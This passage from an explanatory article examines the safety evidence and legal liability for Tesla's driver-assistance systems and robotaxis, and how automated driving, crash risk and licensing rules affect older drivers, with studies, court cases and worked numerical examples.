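Tesla says its newer system does. In Europe, Teslas had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometers with the system on and 627 in 1,296 million kilometers of manual driving, according to EVwire. That is about a quarter of the manual rate per kilometer, and comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids one serious flaw in the company's American figures. Tesla uses those figures to claim that the system is about seven times safer than the average driver. Reuters found that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which are often milder. Because of this error alone, an earlier claim that the system was ten times safer was more than three times what a like-for-like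 comparison supported.

The European advantage shrinks off the highway. In the Netherlands, Teslas had three collisions in 7 million kilometers on other roads with the system on, and 109 in 153 million kilometers of manual driving, according to Tesla North (2026). With only three collisions, the true rate with the system on could plausibly be anywhere from 88 percent lower than the manual rate to 75 percent higher.

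Drivers also choose when to use the system. Tesla concedes that its fleet-wide comparisons do not account for heavy traffic, bad weather or difficult merges. If a driver switches the system off before a hard merge, the riskiest part of her trip counts as manual driving. Every collision rate with the system on also describes the driver and the software together, so the rate could be low even if the car needs help on every trip. European governments may soon decide how much weight this evidence deserves. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) expects a vote on EU approval of the system, possibly on December 15 (*Q&A*, 2026).

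### Who answers in law

If the person behind the wheel must watch the road, the law generally treats her as the driver. Prosecutors charged the driver in the Philadelphia crash with homicide while driving under the influence, and her case was still pending when Newsday reported on it in March 2026. The manufacturer may also owe damages if its design or marketing contributed to a crash.

Countries divide responsibility differently when the person in the driver's seat is allowed to look away from the road. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which is not yet fully in force, that person is the "user-in-charge" while an authorized system drives, and is not guilty of an offense because of how the car drives itself. This protection ends if the car asks them to take over and they have not done so by the end of a set transition period. The user-in-charge must still be fit and licensed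 to drive, and the protection does not cover being drunk.

The Act also covers the moments after a driver takes over from the car. If a mistake the car made earlier leads to an offense once she has control, she is still protected unless her own driving falls below that of a "careful and competent driver." But she has to prove that the system was driving at the relevant time, so she will depend on the car's records.

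Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains that another party, the "authorised self-driving entity," takes on responsibility for how the car drives. This entity may be the manufacturer. Insurers compensate victims under an earlier law.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, requires more of the person in the driver's seat. She may turn her attention away, but must take over without delay when the car prompts her or when she should recognize from obvious circumstances that the system can no longer work as intended. A police officer waving cars through a red light might be such a circumstance, even without an alert from the car. The vehicle's registered keeper is liable to victims within set limits, whether or not anyone was at fault, so compensation doesn't have to wait for a court to decide who was driving.

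When a car has no driver, both countries place responsibility on the organization behind it. In Britain, a licensed operator must oversee the trip. Anyone who uses a vehicle with neither a driver nor this oversight can go to prison for up to two years, or for life if the vehicle kills someone. German law requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off or authorize maneuvers remotely, and the keeper remains liable to victims. A robotaxi passenger has no duty to drive in either country.

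Many partly automated cars fall outside these new rules. A British driver using Tesla's supervised system has no immunity unless the government authorizes the system as self-driving. Haghani argues in *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here* that Australia's licensing and road-safety laws were never designed for such systems.

### The Florida verdict

American courts usually deal with these questions one crash at a time. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

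In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the company was ordered to pay $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

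Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court in July to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief for Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for an inattentive driver's crash, but the appeal could overturn it.

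Other cases have ended without a verdict. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports a settlement in September. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the case concerned a Model S that hit a fire truck on a California freeway in 2023, and the terms are confidential. Settlements like this compensate families but don't establish who was legally responsible.

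Courts may first have to establish who was driving. In 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said Autopilot was on, and the woman's family sued both him and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Investigators later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

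### Do drivers take the blame for the software?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A Level 2 driver can fit this description. The company decides what the software does and when it warns the driver. The company also chooses the automation level, which Tesla calls "fundamentally a delineation of responsibility."

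Manufacturers and their allies reply that drivers accepted the duty to supervise. Tesla tells them to watch the road, and they can switch the system off at any time. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the Florida jury found McGee primarily responsible. This reply is convincing when a driver looks for a phone, gets drunk or presses the accelerator, because avoiding those things doesn't take quick reflexes or special skill.

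That argument is much less convincing when an attentive driver had one second to notice that her car had misread a merge, because agreeing to a task doesn't make it possible. Companies can also weaken the driver's duty to supervise, which they rely on. Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would soon let people "text and drive, essentially," while its website still required active supervision.

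Tesla has also asked European regulators to let the system start maneuvers even when it has detected that the driver is distracted. Nearly 13 million of 513 million American lane changes came within seven seconds of a warning about the driver's attention, a share of 2.5 percent that Tesla presents as reassuringly low. A manufacturer that knows this about its customers should share responsibility for any crashes that result, though this need not excuse the drivers. The Florida jury divided responsibility between the manufacturer and the driver.

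### What a driver needs to know

Anyone who uses a partly automated car should check the manual to find out whether she may ever look away from the road. If not, she is supervising the car, even when it lets her take her hands off the wheel. If she may, she needs to know on which roads and at what speeds, what the takeover alert looks and sounds like, and how long she has to respond. Either way, she must be sober, awake and in the driver's seat. The system's name is a poor guide to what it allows, and a software update can change how the system behaves.

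If she has to supervise the system, she should take over before merges, complex roundabouts, school zones, rail crossings, roadworks and places where someone is directing traffic. She should check the car's speed against the posted limit and leave automatic emergency braking on. Driving regularly without the system should help her stay in practice.

Drivers shouldn't assume that a driverless car that has stopped will wait for them. At a four-way stop, it is safest to follow the legal order, move off steadily when it is clearly their turn, and be ready to brake if the other car starts too. The car may not recognize a wave, so slowing early or leaving an obvious gap is a better way to yield. Drivers behind a robotaxi should leave enough room for an unexpected stop and check for pedestrians before going around it, since it may have stopped for them. They also shouldn't follow it past cones,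 a stopped school bus or a police officer's signal, because they will be held responsible for their own mistake.

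## Older drivers

Some older people hope that driverless cars will arrive before they have to stop driving. Early in 2020, *The Hype of Self-Driving Cars Versus the Reality*, from AARP, a membership organization for older Americans, described baby boomers who expected to stop driving as more receptive to the technology than other consumers. John Rich, then chief operating officer of Ford's driverless-car business, said his 82-year-old father couldn't wait to get in one, partly because he felt vulnerable when ride-hailing drivers realized he lived alone. Ford planned to start a commercial robotaxi service by the end of 2021 but abandoned the project in 2022, and Rich's father would now be 88 or 89.

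In Waymo's *Key Conversations*, a guide for families, Tom Egan, who runs an Arizona charity for older people, says the technology could eliminate "the really painful conversation" about when to stop driving. According to the guide, people outlive a safe driving age by seven to ten years. A 2002 study by Daniel Foley and colleagues instead estimated how long people live after they stop driving, with similar results: about seven years for American men in their early seventies and about ten for women. A woman who is 75 now and expects to stop driving at 85 would need driverless cars to be available on her street by about 2036 to avoid spending those years without a car.

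### How crash risk changes with age

The United States had almost 52 million licensed drivers aged 65 and over in 2022, 77 percent more than in 2004, according to the CDC, the federal public health agency. Cox's *Older drivers* puts the number aged 70 and over at about 35 million in 2023. Great Britain had 6.35 million drivers in that age group in August 2025, and the Department for Transport's *Introducing mandatory eyesight testing for older drivers* (2026) forecasts nearly 7 million by 2030. About 77 percent of British drivers renew their licenses when they reach 70.

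Americans in their 70s now have fewer fatal crashes per licensed driver and fewer police-reported crashes per mile than middle-aged drivers, according to IIHS's *Crash rates for drivers in their 70s drop below those of middle-aged*, which describes a 2020 study. In 2015, IIHS's *Decline in crash risk spurs better outlook for older drivers* reported that older drivers were still more likely to crash per mile. IIHS credits better health and safer vehicles for much of the improvement.

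Crash risk rises late in life, but from a low point. In data from 1995 to 2010, the AAA Foundation found that drivers in their 60s had the fewest crashes per mile. Drivers in their 70s had about the same rate as drivers in their 30s, and the youngest drivers had by far the highest.

IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) shows that the fatal crash rate per mile starts to rise noticeably in the 70–74 age group and is highest among drivers aged 85 and over. This is mainly because older people are more easily injured, especially in the chest, and recover less well. In 2003 Guohua Li and colleagues estimated that this frailty explained 60 to 95 percent of older drivers' excess death rate per mile, depending on their age and sex. They found that more frequent crashes clearly contributed only from age 75.

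British casualty rates need the same care, because they count drivers who were hurt, whoever caused the crash. According to the Department for Transport, drivers aged 76 and over are killed or seriously injured more often per mile than any group except those under 30. A frail driver adds to that rate even when someone else runs into her.

Crash rates per mile also make people who drive little look worse. A 40-mile freeway commute and a 4-mile trip to the shops may each include ten intersections. If every intersection carries the same risk, the shorter trip has ten times the crash risk per mile. In 2006 Jim Langford and colleagues compared Dutch drivers who covered similar distances and found that most of those aged 75 and over were safer than younger drivers. Only those who drove less than about 3,000 kilometers a year had a high crash rate, and some of them may have cut back because they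 found driving difficult.

Traffic deaths among Americans aged 65 and over rose by 29 percent in ten years, while the number of licensed drivers that age rose by 36 percent, according to NHTSA. Deaths per licensed older driver therefore fell by about 5 percent, although the death count also includes passengers and pedestrians.

### Turning across oncoming traffic

The characteristic crash of older drivers happens when they turn across traffic. In 2015, Jessica Cicchino and Anne McCartt of IIHS studied detailed investigations of serious American crashes. Inadequate looking, which includes looking and failing to see, was the critical error for 33 percent of drivers aged 70 and over and 22 percent of those aged 35 to 54. Misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed was the critical error for 6 percent of the older group and 3 percent of the younger. About two-thirds of the older drivers' looking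 errors, and 77 percent of their gap and speed errors, happened during left turns at intersections.

A left turn in America, or a right turn in Britain, requires several judgments at once. The driver has to find a gap, estimate how fast the next car is coming, guess whether it will slow or turn, and check that nobody is crossing the street she wants to enter. Keri Braitman and colleagues found in 2007 that the errors drivers make change with age. When drivers in their 70s failed, they more often saw the other vehicle but wrongly thought they had time to go, while those 80 and over mostly didn't see it.

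Loren Staplin and colleagues found in the 1990s that older drivers tended to judge gaps by distance and made too little allowance for speed. Suppose a turn takes 5 seconds and a driver goes whenever the next car is at least 90 meters away. If that car is 90 meters away and going 30 miles an hour, she has 6.7 seconds, which is enough to finish the turn. At 50 miles an hour she has 4 seconds, which is not enough. Her habit could work for years on slower streets near her home but fail on a faster road.

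Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old in Colorado, had a serious crash of this sort two years ago. "I made a wrong decision," she says in NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026). Older drivers can avoid much of the difficulty by going around the block or using intersections where a green arrow lets them turn while oncoming traffic is stopped. Researchers quoted in Newcastle University's *Are self-driving cars really the answer for older drivers?* (2019) have seen British drivers plan whole trips without right turns.

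### Different weaknesses

Waymo's cars have had very few injury crashes at intersections, where older drivers have the most trouble. Radar directly measures the speed of an oncoming car, and cameras on every side reduce the chance of missing it. The cars have more trouble with an officer's hand signal or a traffic break, because they have to work out what somebody wants.

A person who has driven for 60 years has met most of these situations before. In 2010 Avinoam Borowsky and colleagues tracked drivers' eyes as the drivers watched films of traffic. When the filmed car approached a junction, experienced drivers, including the older ones, looked toward the road another car might come from, while young beginners looked mostly straight ahead. Experience helps most when there is time to use it. At a quiet four-way stop, an older driver can take an extra second to judge what the others will do,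 but in a fast merge she may understand the situation and still respond too late.

Many older people already restrict their driving much as a company restricts its robotaxis. Ian Fairclough, a 77-year-old volunteer in the Newcastle research, avoided bad weather, busy mornings and late nights. A robotaxi can't drive outside its operating domain, but he could still make an exception for a hospital appointment on a wet evening. He would then be driving in the conditions he found hardest, with little recent practice.

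Older drivers will also have to interact with driverless cars. When an older driver and a driverless car both hesitate at a four-way stop, each yields to the other and neither moves, as in a game of chicken where both players give way. The driver may also find the car's false starts harder to interpret than a younger driver would.

### What happens when people stop driving

Waymo's guide says that people who stop driving are twice as likely to become depressed. In 2016 Stanford Chihuri and colleagues combined five studies and found that the odds of depressive symptoms were 1.91 times as high among former drivers as among current drivers. Doubling the odds does not quite double the risk. If 15 percent of current drivers had such symptoms, about 25 percent of former drivers would. The wider review also linked giving up driving to worse physical health, faster cognitive decline and earlier death.

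Illness can cause older drivers both to stop driving and to become depressed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 older drivers, 200 become seriously ill. Half of the ill drivers stop driving, and 40 percent become depressed, both among those who stop and among those who continue. Of the 800 healthy drivers, 10 percent stop, and 10 percent become depressed in both groups.

| | People | Depressed | Share |
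|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped driving | 180 | 48 | 27% |
| Kept driving | 820 | 112 | 14% |

Depression looks almost twice as common among older people who stopped driving, although stopping harmed nobody. Researchers adjust for the illnesses they know about, but early dementia or a gradual loss of confidence is often missing from medical records. Depression can also come first and lead someone to stop going out.

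Some evidence suggests that losing transport is harmful in itself. Ellen Freeman and colleagues followed older people in Maryland and found in 2006 that former drivers were nearly five times as likely as current drivers to enter long-term care, even after the researchers adjusted for health. People with no other driver in the household were also more likely to enter care, perhaps because a spouse who can drive them to the doctor helps them stay at home. In Baltimore, Briana Mezuk and George Rebok found that people who stopped driving lost some of their friends over 13 years, even if they could use public transport, but the support they received from friends and relatives did not decline.

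In a 2012 Ontario study, Donald Redelmeier and colleagues compared the records of about 100,000 patients, many of whom weren't old, before and after doctors warned them that they might be unfit to drive. Emergency department visits for crashes in which the patients were driving fell from 4.76 to 2.73 per 1,000 patients a year. Emergency visits for depression rose, and patients went back less often to the doctor who had warned them. Because the study compared patients with themselves, lifelong differences in health and personality can't explain these changes, but a new diagnosis could have prompted both the warning and the depression.

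Egan says isolation starts with missed medical appointments and fewer trips to the grocery store or to see friends. His charity runs vans for residents of about 25 apartment complexes and drove more than 400,000 miles in a year, but he can't staff the vans around the clock. If the harm comes from losing transport, a driverless van at night might prevent some of it, but it would do much less for someone whose illness is the real cause.

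### Crash-avoidance features and supervised cars

Automatic emergency braking has the best record of any driver-assistance feature, but most of the evidence is about crashes into the vehicle ahead. Braitman and colleagues found that drivers aged 80 and over had relatively few rear-end crashes. These drivers might benefit more from newer systems that also brake when a driver starts to turn in front of an oncoming car.

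Older drivers also tend to get new features late. IIHS's *'Retirement vehicles' raise the risk of crash fatalities for older drivers* reports that many people keep one car for the rest of their driving years. Drivers aged 75 and over are less likely than middle-aged drivers to have a car with good crash-test ratings. Replacing an old car with a sturdier one that brakes automatically may help a frail driver more than any feature that steers.

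After Spalding's crash, her son, who already drove a Tesla, got her one with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which usually costs $99 a month. The car handles the steep road to her house and has stopped on a narrow dirt track to let an SUV squeeze past. She told NPR that it did things more safely than she would. Tesla has more than 1.7 million active subscriptions to the system but hasn't disclosed how many belong to older people.

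Alexandra Mueller of IIHS calls supervising such a system "very unsafe" for drivers whose abilities have declined with age. Bryan Reimer, who studies drivers and technology at MIT, wouldn't recommend the system to his own family. A researcher who works with older drivers writes in The Conversation that a car doing more of the driving can make it harder to see when somebody should give up driving.

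Still, the relevant comparison for Spalding is with her own driving. Suppose a declining driver would crash once every 125,000 miles on her own, about twice the average rate, and her car's software would crash once every 13,000 miles unsupervised.

| Share of the software's dangerous mistakes she catches | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 65,000 |
| 90% | 130,000 |
| 95% | 260,000 |

The older driver in this example is safer with the system only if she catches about nine in ten of its dangerous mistakes. If she catches 95 percent, she is as safe as an average driver. If she catches 80 percent, she crashes almost twice as often as she would without the system. She can't tell from two years without a crash how many she catches, because at 7,500 miles a year even the worst rate in the table means a crash only about every nine years.

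### Can older drivers take over in time?

Newcastle University did the best-known British research on how age affects takeovers in a Level 3 car. It tested 76 volunteers, aged 20 to 35 or 60 to 81, in a simulator. They turned away from the wheel and read aloud from a tablet until the car prompted them to take back control, then had to get around a stationary vehicle.

In clear conditions, the older group took about 8.3 seconds to deal with the obstacle and the younger group about 7. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 35 meters in that extra time. The older drivers also used the wheel and pedals less smoothly. In bad weather the younger drivers slowed down more, which brought the two groups' reaction times closer together. In the city scenario, the older group had 20 collisions and critical encounters, compared with 12 in the younger group.

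These differences probably understate the problem for the oldest drivers, because the older volunteers were unusually active and nobody was over 81. The results are also from 2019 or earlier. Other experiments have been more encouraging. In 2016 Moritz Körber and colleagues found that drivers over 60 took over as quickly as young ones and braked more often and harder, which left them a larger safety margin. A 2022 review by Clément Gasne and colleagues found that studies still gave conflicting results on how much age slows a takeover.

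In a later Newcastle experiment, Shuo Li and colleagues found that drivers, especially older ones, did best when the car kept them informed of its status and explained why they had to take over. International rules require Level 3 cars to give drivers at least 10 seconds to take over before the cars begin to stop by themselves. The older volunteers in Newcastle took 8.3 seconds on average, which leaves little room for people who are much slower.

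### Robotaxis for people who don't drive

Slower reactions don't stop older people from using robotaxis, because passengers never have to take over the driving. The obstacles are limited service areas, fares, and getting to and from the car.

Nearly 80 percent of older Americans live in suburbs or the countryside, according to a Brookings figure in Waymo's guide. Some of those suburbs are inside Waymo's fifteen service areas, but most are not. Many of the people who would benefit most from robotaxis live where the cars would have few other passengers.

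Rides are more affordable than they look for someone who sells her car, because she no longer pays for insurance, registration, repairs or fuel. At the average San Francisco fare of $20.43 in 2025, two round trips a week cost about $4,250 a year. If an old car costs $4,000 a year to keep, the same money pays for 196 one-way rides, or nearly four a week. Retirees who need daily rides, or who live on small pensions in places with cheap insurance, would do worse.

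A robotaxi also can't offer an arm to somebody on icy steps, fold a walker into the trunk or find the right hospital entrance. Rich's father wanted to avoid drivers, but other passengers rely on them for this help. A relative or paid companion could provide it, though someone with a companion available may not need a driverless car.

A driverless car has no driver to check on a passenger who stops responding. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door. False alarms like this are a nuisance for healthy riders, but companies can't simply reduce the number of calls, because one could save the life of an 88-year-old passenger who has fainted.

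### What the rules require

Countries ask very different things of people who want to keep driving.

| Place | Age at which the rules change | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 70, then at least every three years | Declare that her eyesight is good enough and list medical conditions |
| Spain | 65, then every five years | Have a medical examination with a vision test |
| Italy | 70, then every three years | Provide a medical certificate with a vision test |
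| New South Wales, Australia | 75 and 85 | Have a yearly medical from 75; from 85, pass a road test every two years or accept a restricted license |

Britain may soon stop letting drivers declare their own eyesight fit for driving. The government consulted on compulsory tests from January 7 to May 11, 2026, and in late November British media reported that it had decided to require them. According to IBTimes UK's *Association of Optometrists, Drivers Aged Over 70 Support Reported UK Elderly Driver* (2026), drivers would have to prove that they meet the legal standard when they renew their licences every three years. The government had not published the details.

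The EU went the other way. In 2023 the European Commission proposed limiting how long licenses last for drivers aged 70 and over, with a medical check or a questionnaire at renewal. newmobility.news' *EU27* (2023) reports that governments dropped the idea, and that Belgium's mobility minister, Georges Gilkinet, welcomed the decision because older drivers were "naturally more cautious." The final directive came into force in November 2025. Car licenses will normally last 15 years, but countries may shorten that for drivers aged 65 and over, according to the European Parliament's *Directive on driving licences* (2025).

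Under the directive, drivers of every age will fill in at least a self-assessment at each licence renewal, unless their country uses another method (European Commission, *Modernised EU rules on driving licences and driving disqualifications enter into force*, 2025). Elżbieta Łukacijewska, a lead negotiator, said leaving this choice to countries would avoid "unnecessary red tape" (EPP Group, *Elderly driving tests remain choice of EU Member States*). Most of the rules apply from November 2029 at the latest.

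### Which policies reduce crashes?

Requiring older drivers to renew their licences in person is one of the safety measures with better evidence behind it. In 2004 David Grabowski and colleagues compared American states and found that the fatality rate among drivers aged 85 and over was 17 percent lower where older drivers had to renew in person. Vision tests, road tests and more frequent renewals made no clear additional difference. Perhaps clerks notice when somebody is confused, or people who doubt their own driving don't turn up.

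Florida began testing the eyesight of drivers aged 80 and over in 2004. Gerald McGwin and colleagues found that the death rate in that age group then fell by 17 percent, while the rate for all ages rose slightly. But about 93 percent of those who tried to renew passed, so removing drivers with poor sight probably explains only part of the fall. Some drivers may have bought new glasses before the test, or given up driving without taking it.

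A review that the Department for Transport commissioned in 2019 found good evidence of a link between eyesight and crashes only for cataracts. The evidence for glaucoma and loss of visual field was mixed, perhaps because people with poor sight avoid driving in the dark and scan the road more. Cataract surgery may reduce the risk. In 2002 Cynthia Owsley and colleagues found that cataract patients who had surgery crashed about half as often as those who didn't, but the patients chose whether to have it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

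Cognitive screening has had worse results. Denmark introduced a test for older drivers in 2006, and Anu Siren and Annette Meng found no fall in the number involved in fatal crashes. Deaths of older people on foot or bicycles went up. Japan tightened its cognitive tests for drivers aged 75 and over in 2017. Haruhiko Inada and colleagues estimated that this led to about 3,700 fewer collisions by the end of 2019, but also about 960 more injuries among older pedestrians and cyclists. People who lose their licenses still have to get to the shops, and walking beside traffic can be dangerous for someone with slow reactions and fragile bones.

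Road tests resemble real driving more closely, but there is little evidence that routine ones reduce crashes. Langford and colleagues compared Sydney, where the oldest drivers had to pass medical and road tests, with Melbourne, where they didn't. Sydney's older drivers did not crash less. Illinois was the only American state that still required a road test based on age, and in July 2026 it raised the age from 79 to 87.

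Restricted licenses allow driving only in daylight, for example, or only below a certain speed. In British Columbia, Glenyth Nasvadi and Andrew Wister found that older drivers with restrictions caused fewer crashes than unrestricted older drivers and kept their licenses longer. The restricted drivers probably drove less, which would reduce crashes even if each mile was no safer. Many people already limit their driving in these ways voluntarily, so a restriction may change little for careful drivers.

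Training older drivers has had mixed results. In a large American trial, Karlene Ball and colleagues found that older people who practiced speed-of-processing exercises on a computer had about half as many at-fault crashes per mile over the next six years as those who received no training. Memory training made no difference. Owsley and colleagues randomly assigned some high-risk drivers with poor vision to an educational program. These drivers said they avoided difficult situations more often afterwards, but they crashed as often as those not assigned to it.

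### Stricter tests or individual judgment?

Families of people who died in crashes have pushed hardest for eye tests in Britain. *Mandatory sight tests for drivers over 70 proposed* (Tomkinson, 2026) names Marie Cunningham and Grace Foulds, who died in 2021 aged 79 and 85, so stricter rules would also protect older people. When drivers declare their own fitness to drive, someone whose sight has faded gradually can sign the form in good faith. British police tested 3,010 drivers and riders at the roadside and found that 1.7 percent could not read a number plate from 20 meters, rising to 10.2 percent among those aged 81 to 90. The police tested some people because they suspected a problem, so the true rates may be lower.

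Age UK (2026), a charity for older people, supports the tests too. An eye test is easier to accept than most checks, because a driver who fails can often get new glasses and pass. It is also free on the NHS from the age of 60. But the standard NHS test doesn't routinely measure the field of vision, which the legal standard covers. Drivers need a wide enough field of vision to notice a car coming from the side.

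The number of crashes an eyesight test could prevent is uncertain. The College of Optometrists' *Poor driver eyesight putting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists at risk* (2026) counts more than 400 crashes a year linked to drivers' poor eyesight, less than half a percent of the roughly 100,000 injury collisions reported in Great Britain each year. Police may miss many cases because they don't test every driver's sight after a crash. The Department for Transport also cites a study in which poor, uncorrected eyesight contributed to 77 percent of a large sample of collisions involving people over 60. That percentage can't apply to this age group's collisions in general if the count of 400 is even roughly right.

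Critics object most strongly to testing drivers' cognition because of their age. New Zealand government guidance now reserves cognitive tests for drivers whose health is concerning or unclear. Alzheimers NZ argues in *Fairer approach to older-driver assessments warmly welcomed* that routine tests made capable drivers anxious, and that even a dementia diagnosis doesn't automatically make someone unsafe. NHTSA agrees that "age alone does not determine driving performance."

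Another objection to testing older drivers is that a test can flag more safe drivers than unsafe ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drivers in their 80s are unsafe, and a test correctly flags 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the safe drivers. It flags 40 unsafe drivers and 95 safe ones. If all 135 lose their licenses, most of the people who stop driving will have been safe drivers, and some will become isolated or start walking along busy roads. If they get a road assessment instead, most can keep driving, but the system has to pay for 135 assessments to find 40 unsafe drivers.

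Drivers can also be checked after bad driving rather than at a set age. Police in Hampshire, England, offer some drivers aged 70 and over an assessment instead of prosecution after stopping them for careless driving. Of those drivers, 51 percent needed their eyesight corrected. This approach spares careful 85-year-olds a test they would pass, but it identifies drivers only after a police officer has seen them make a mistake.
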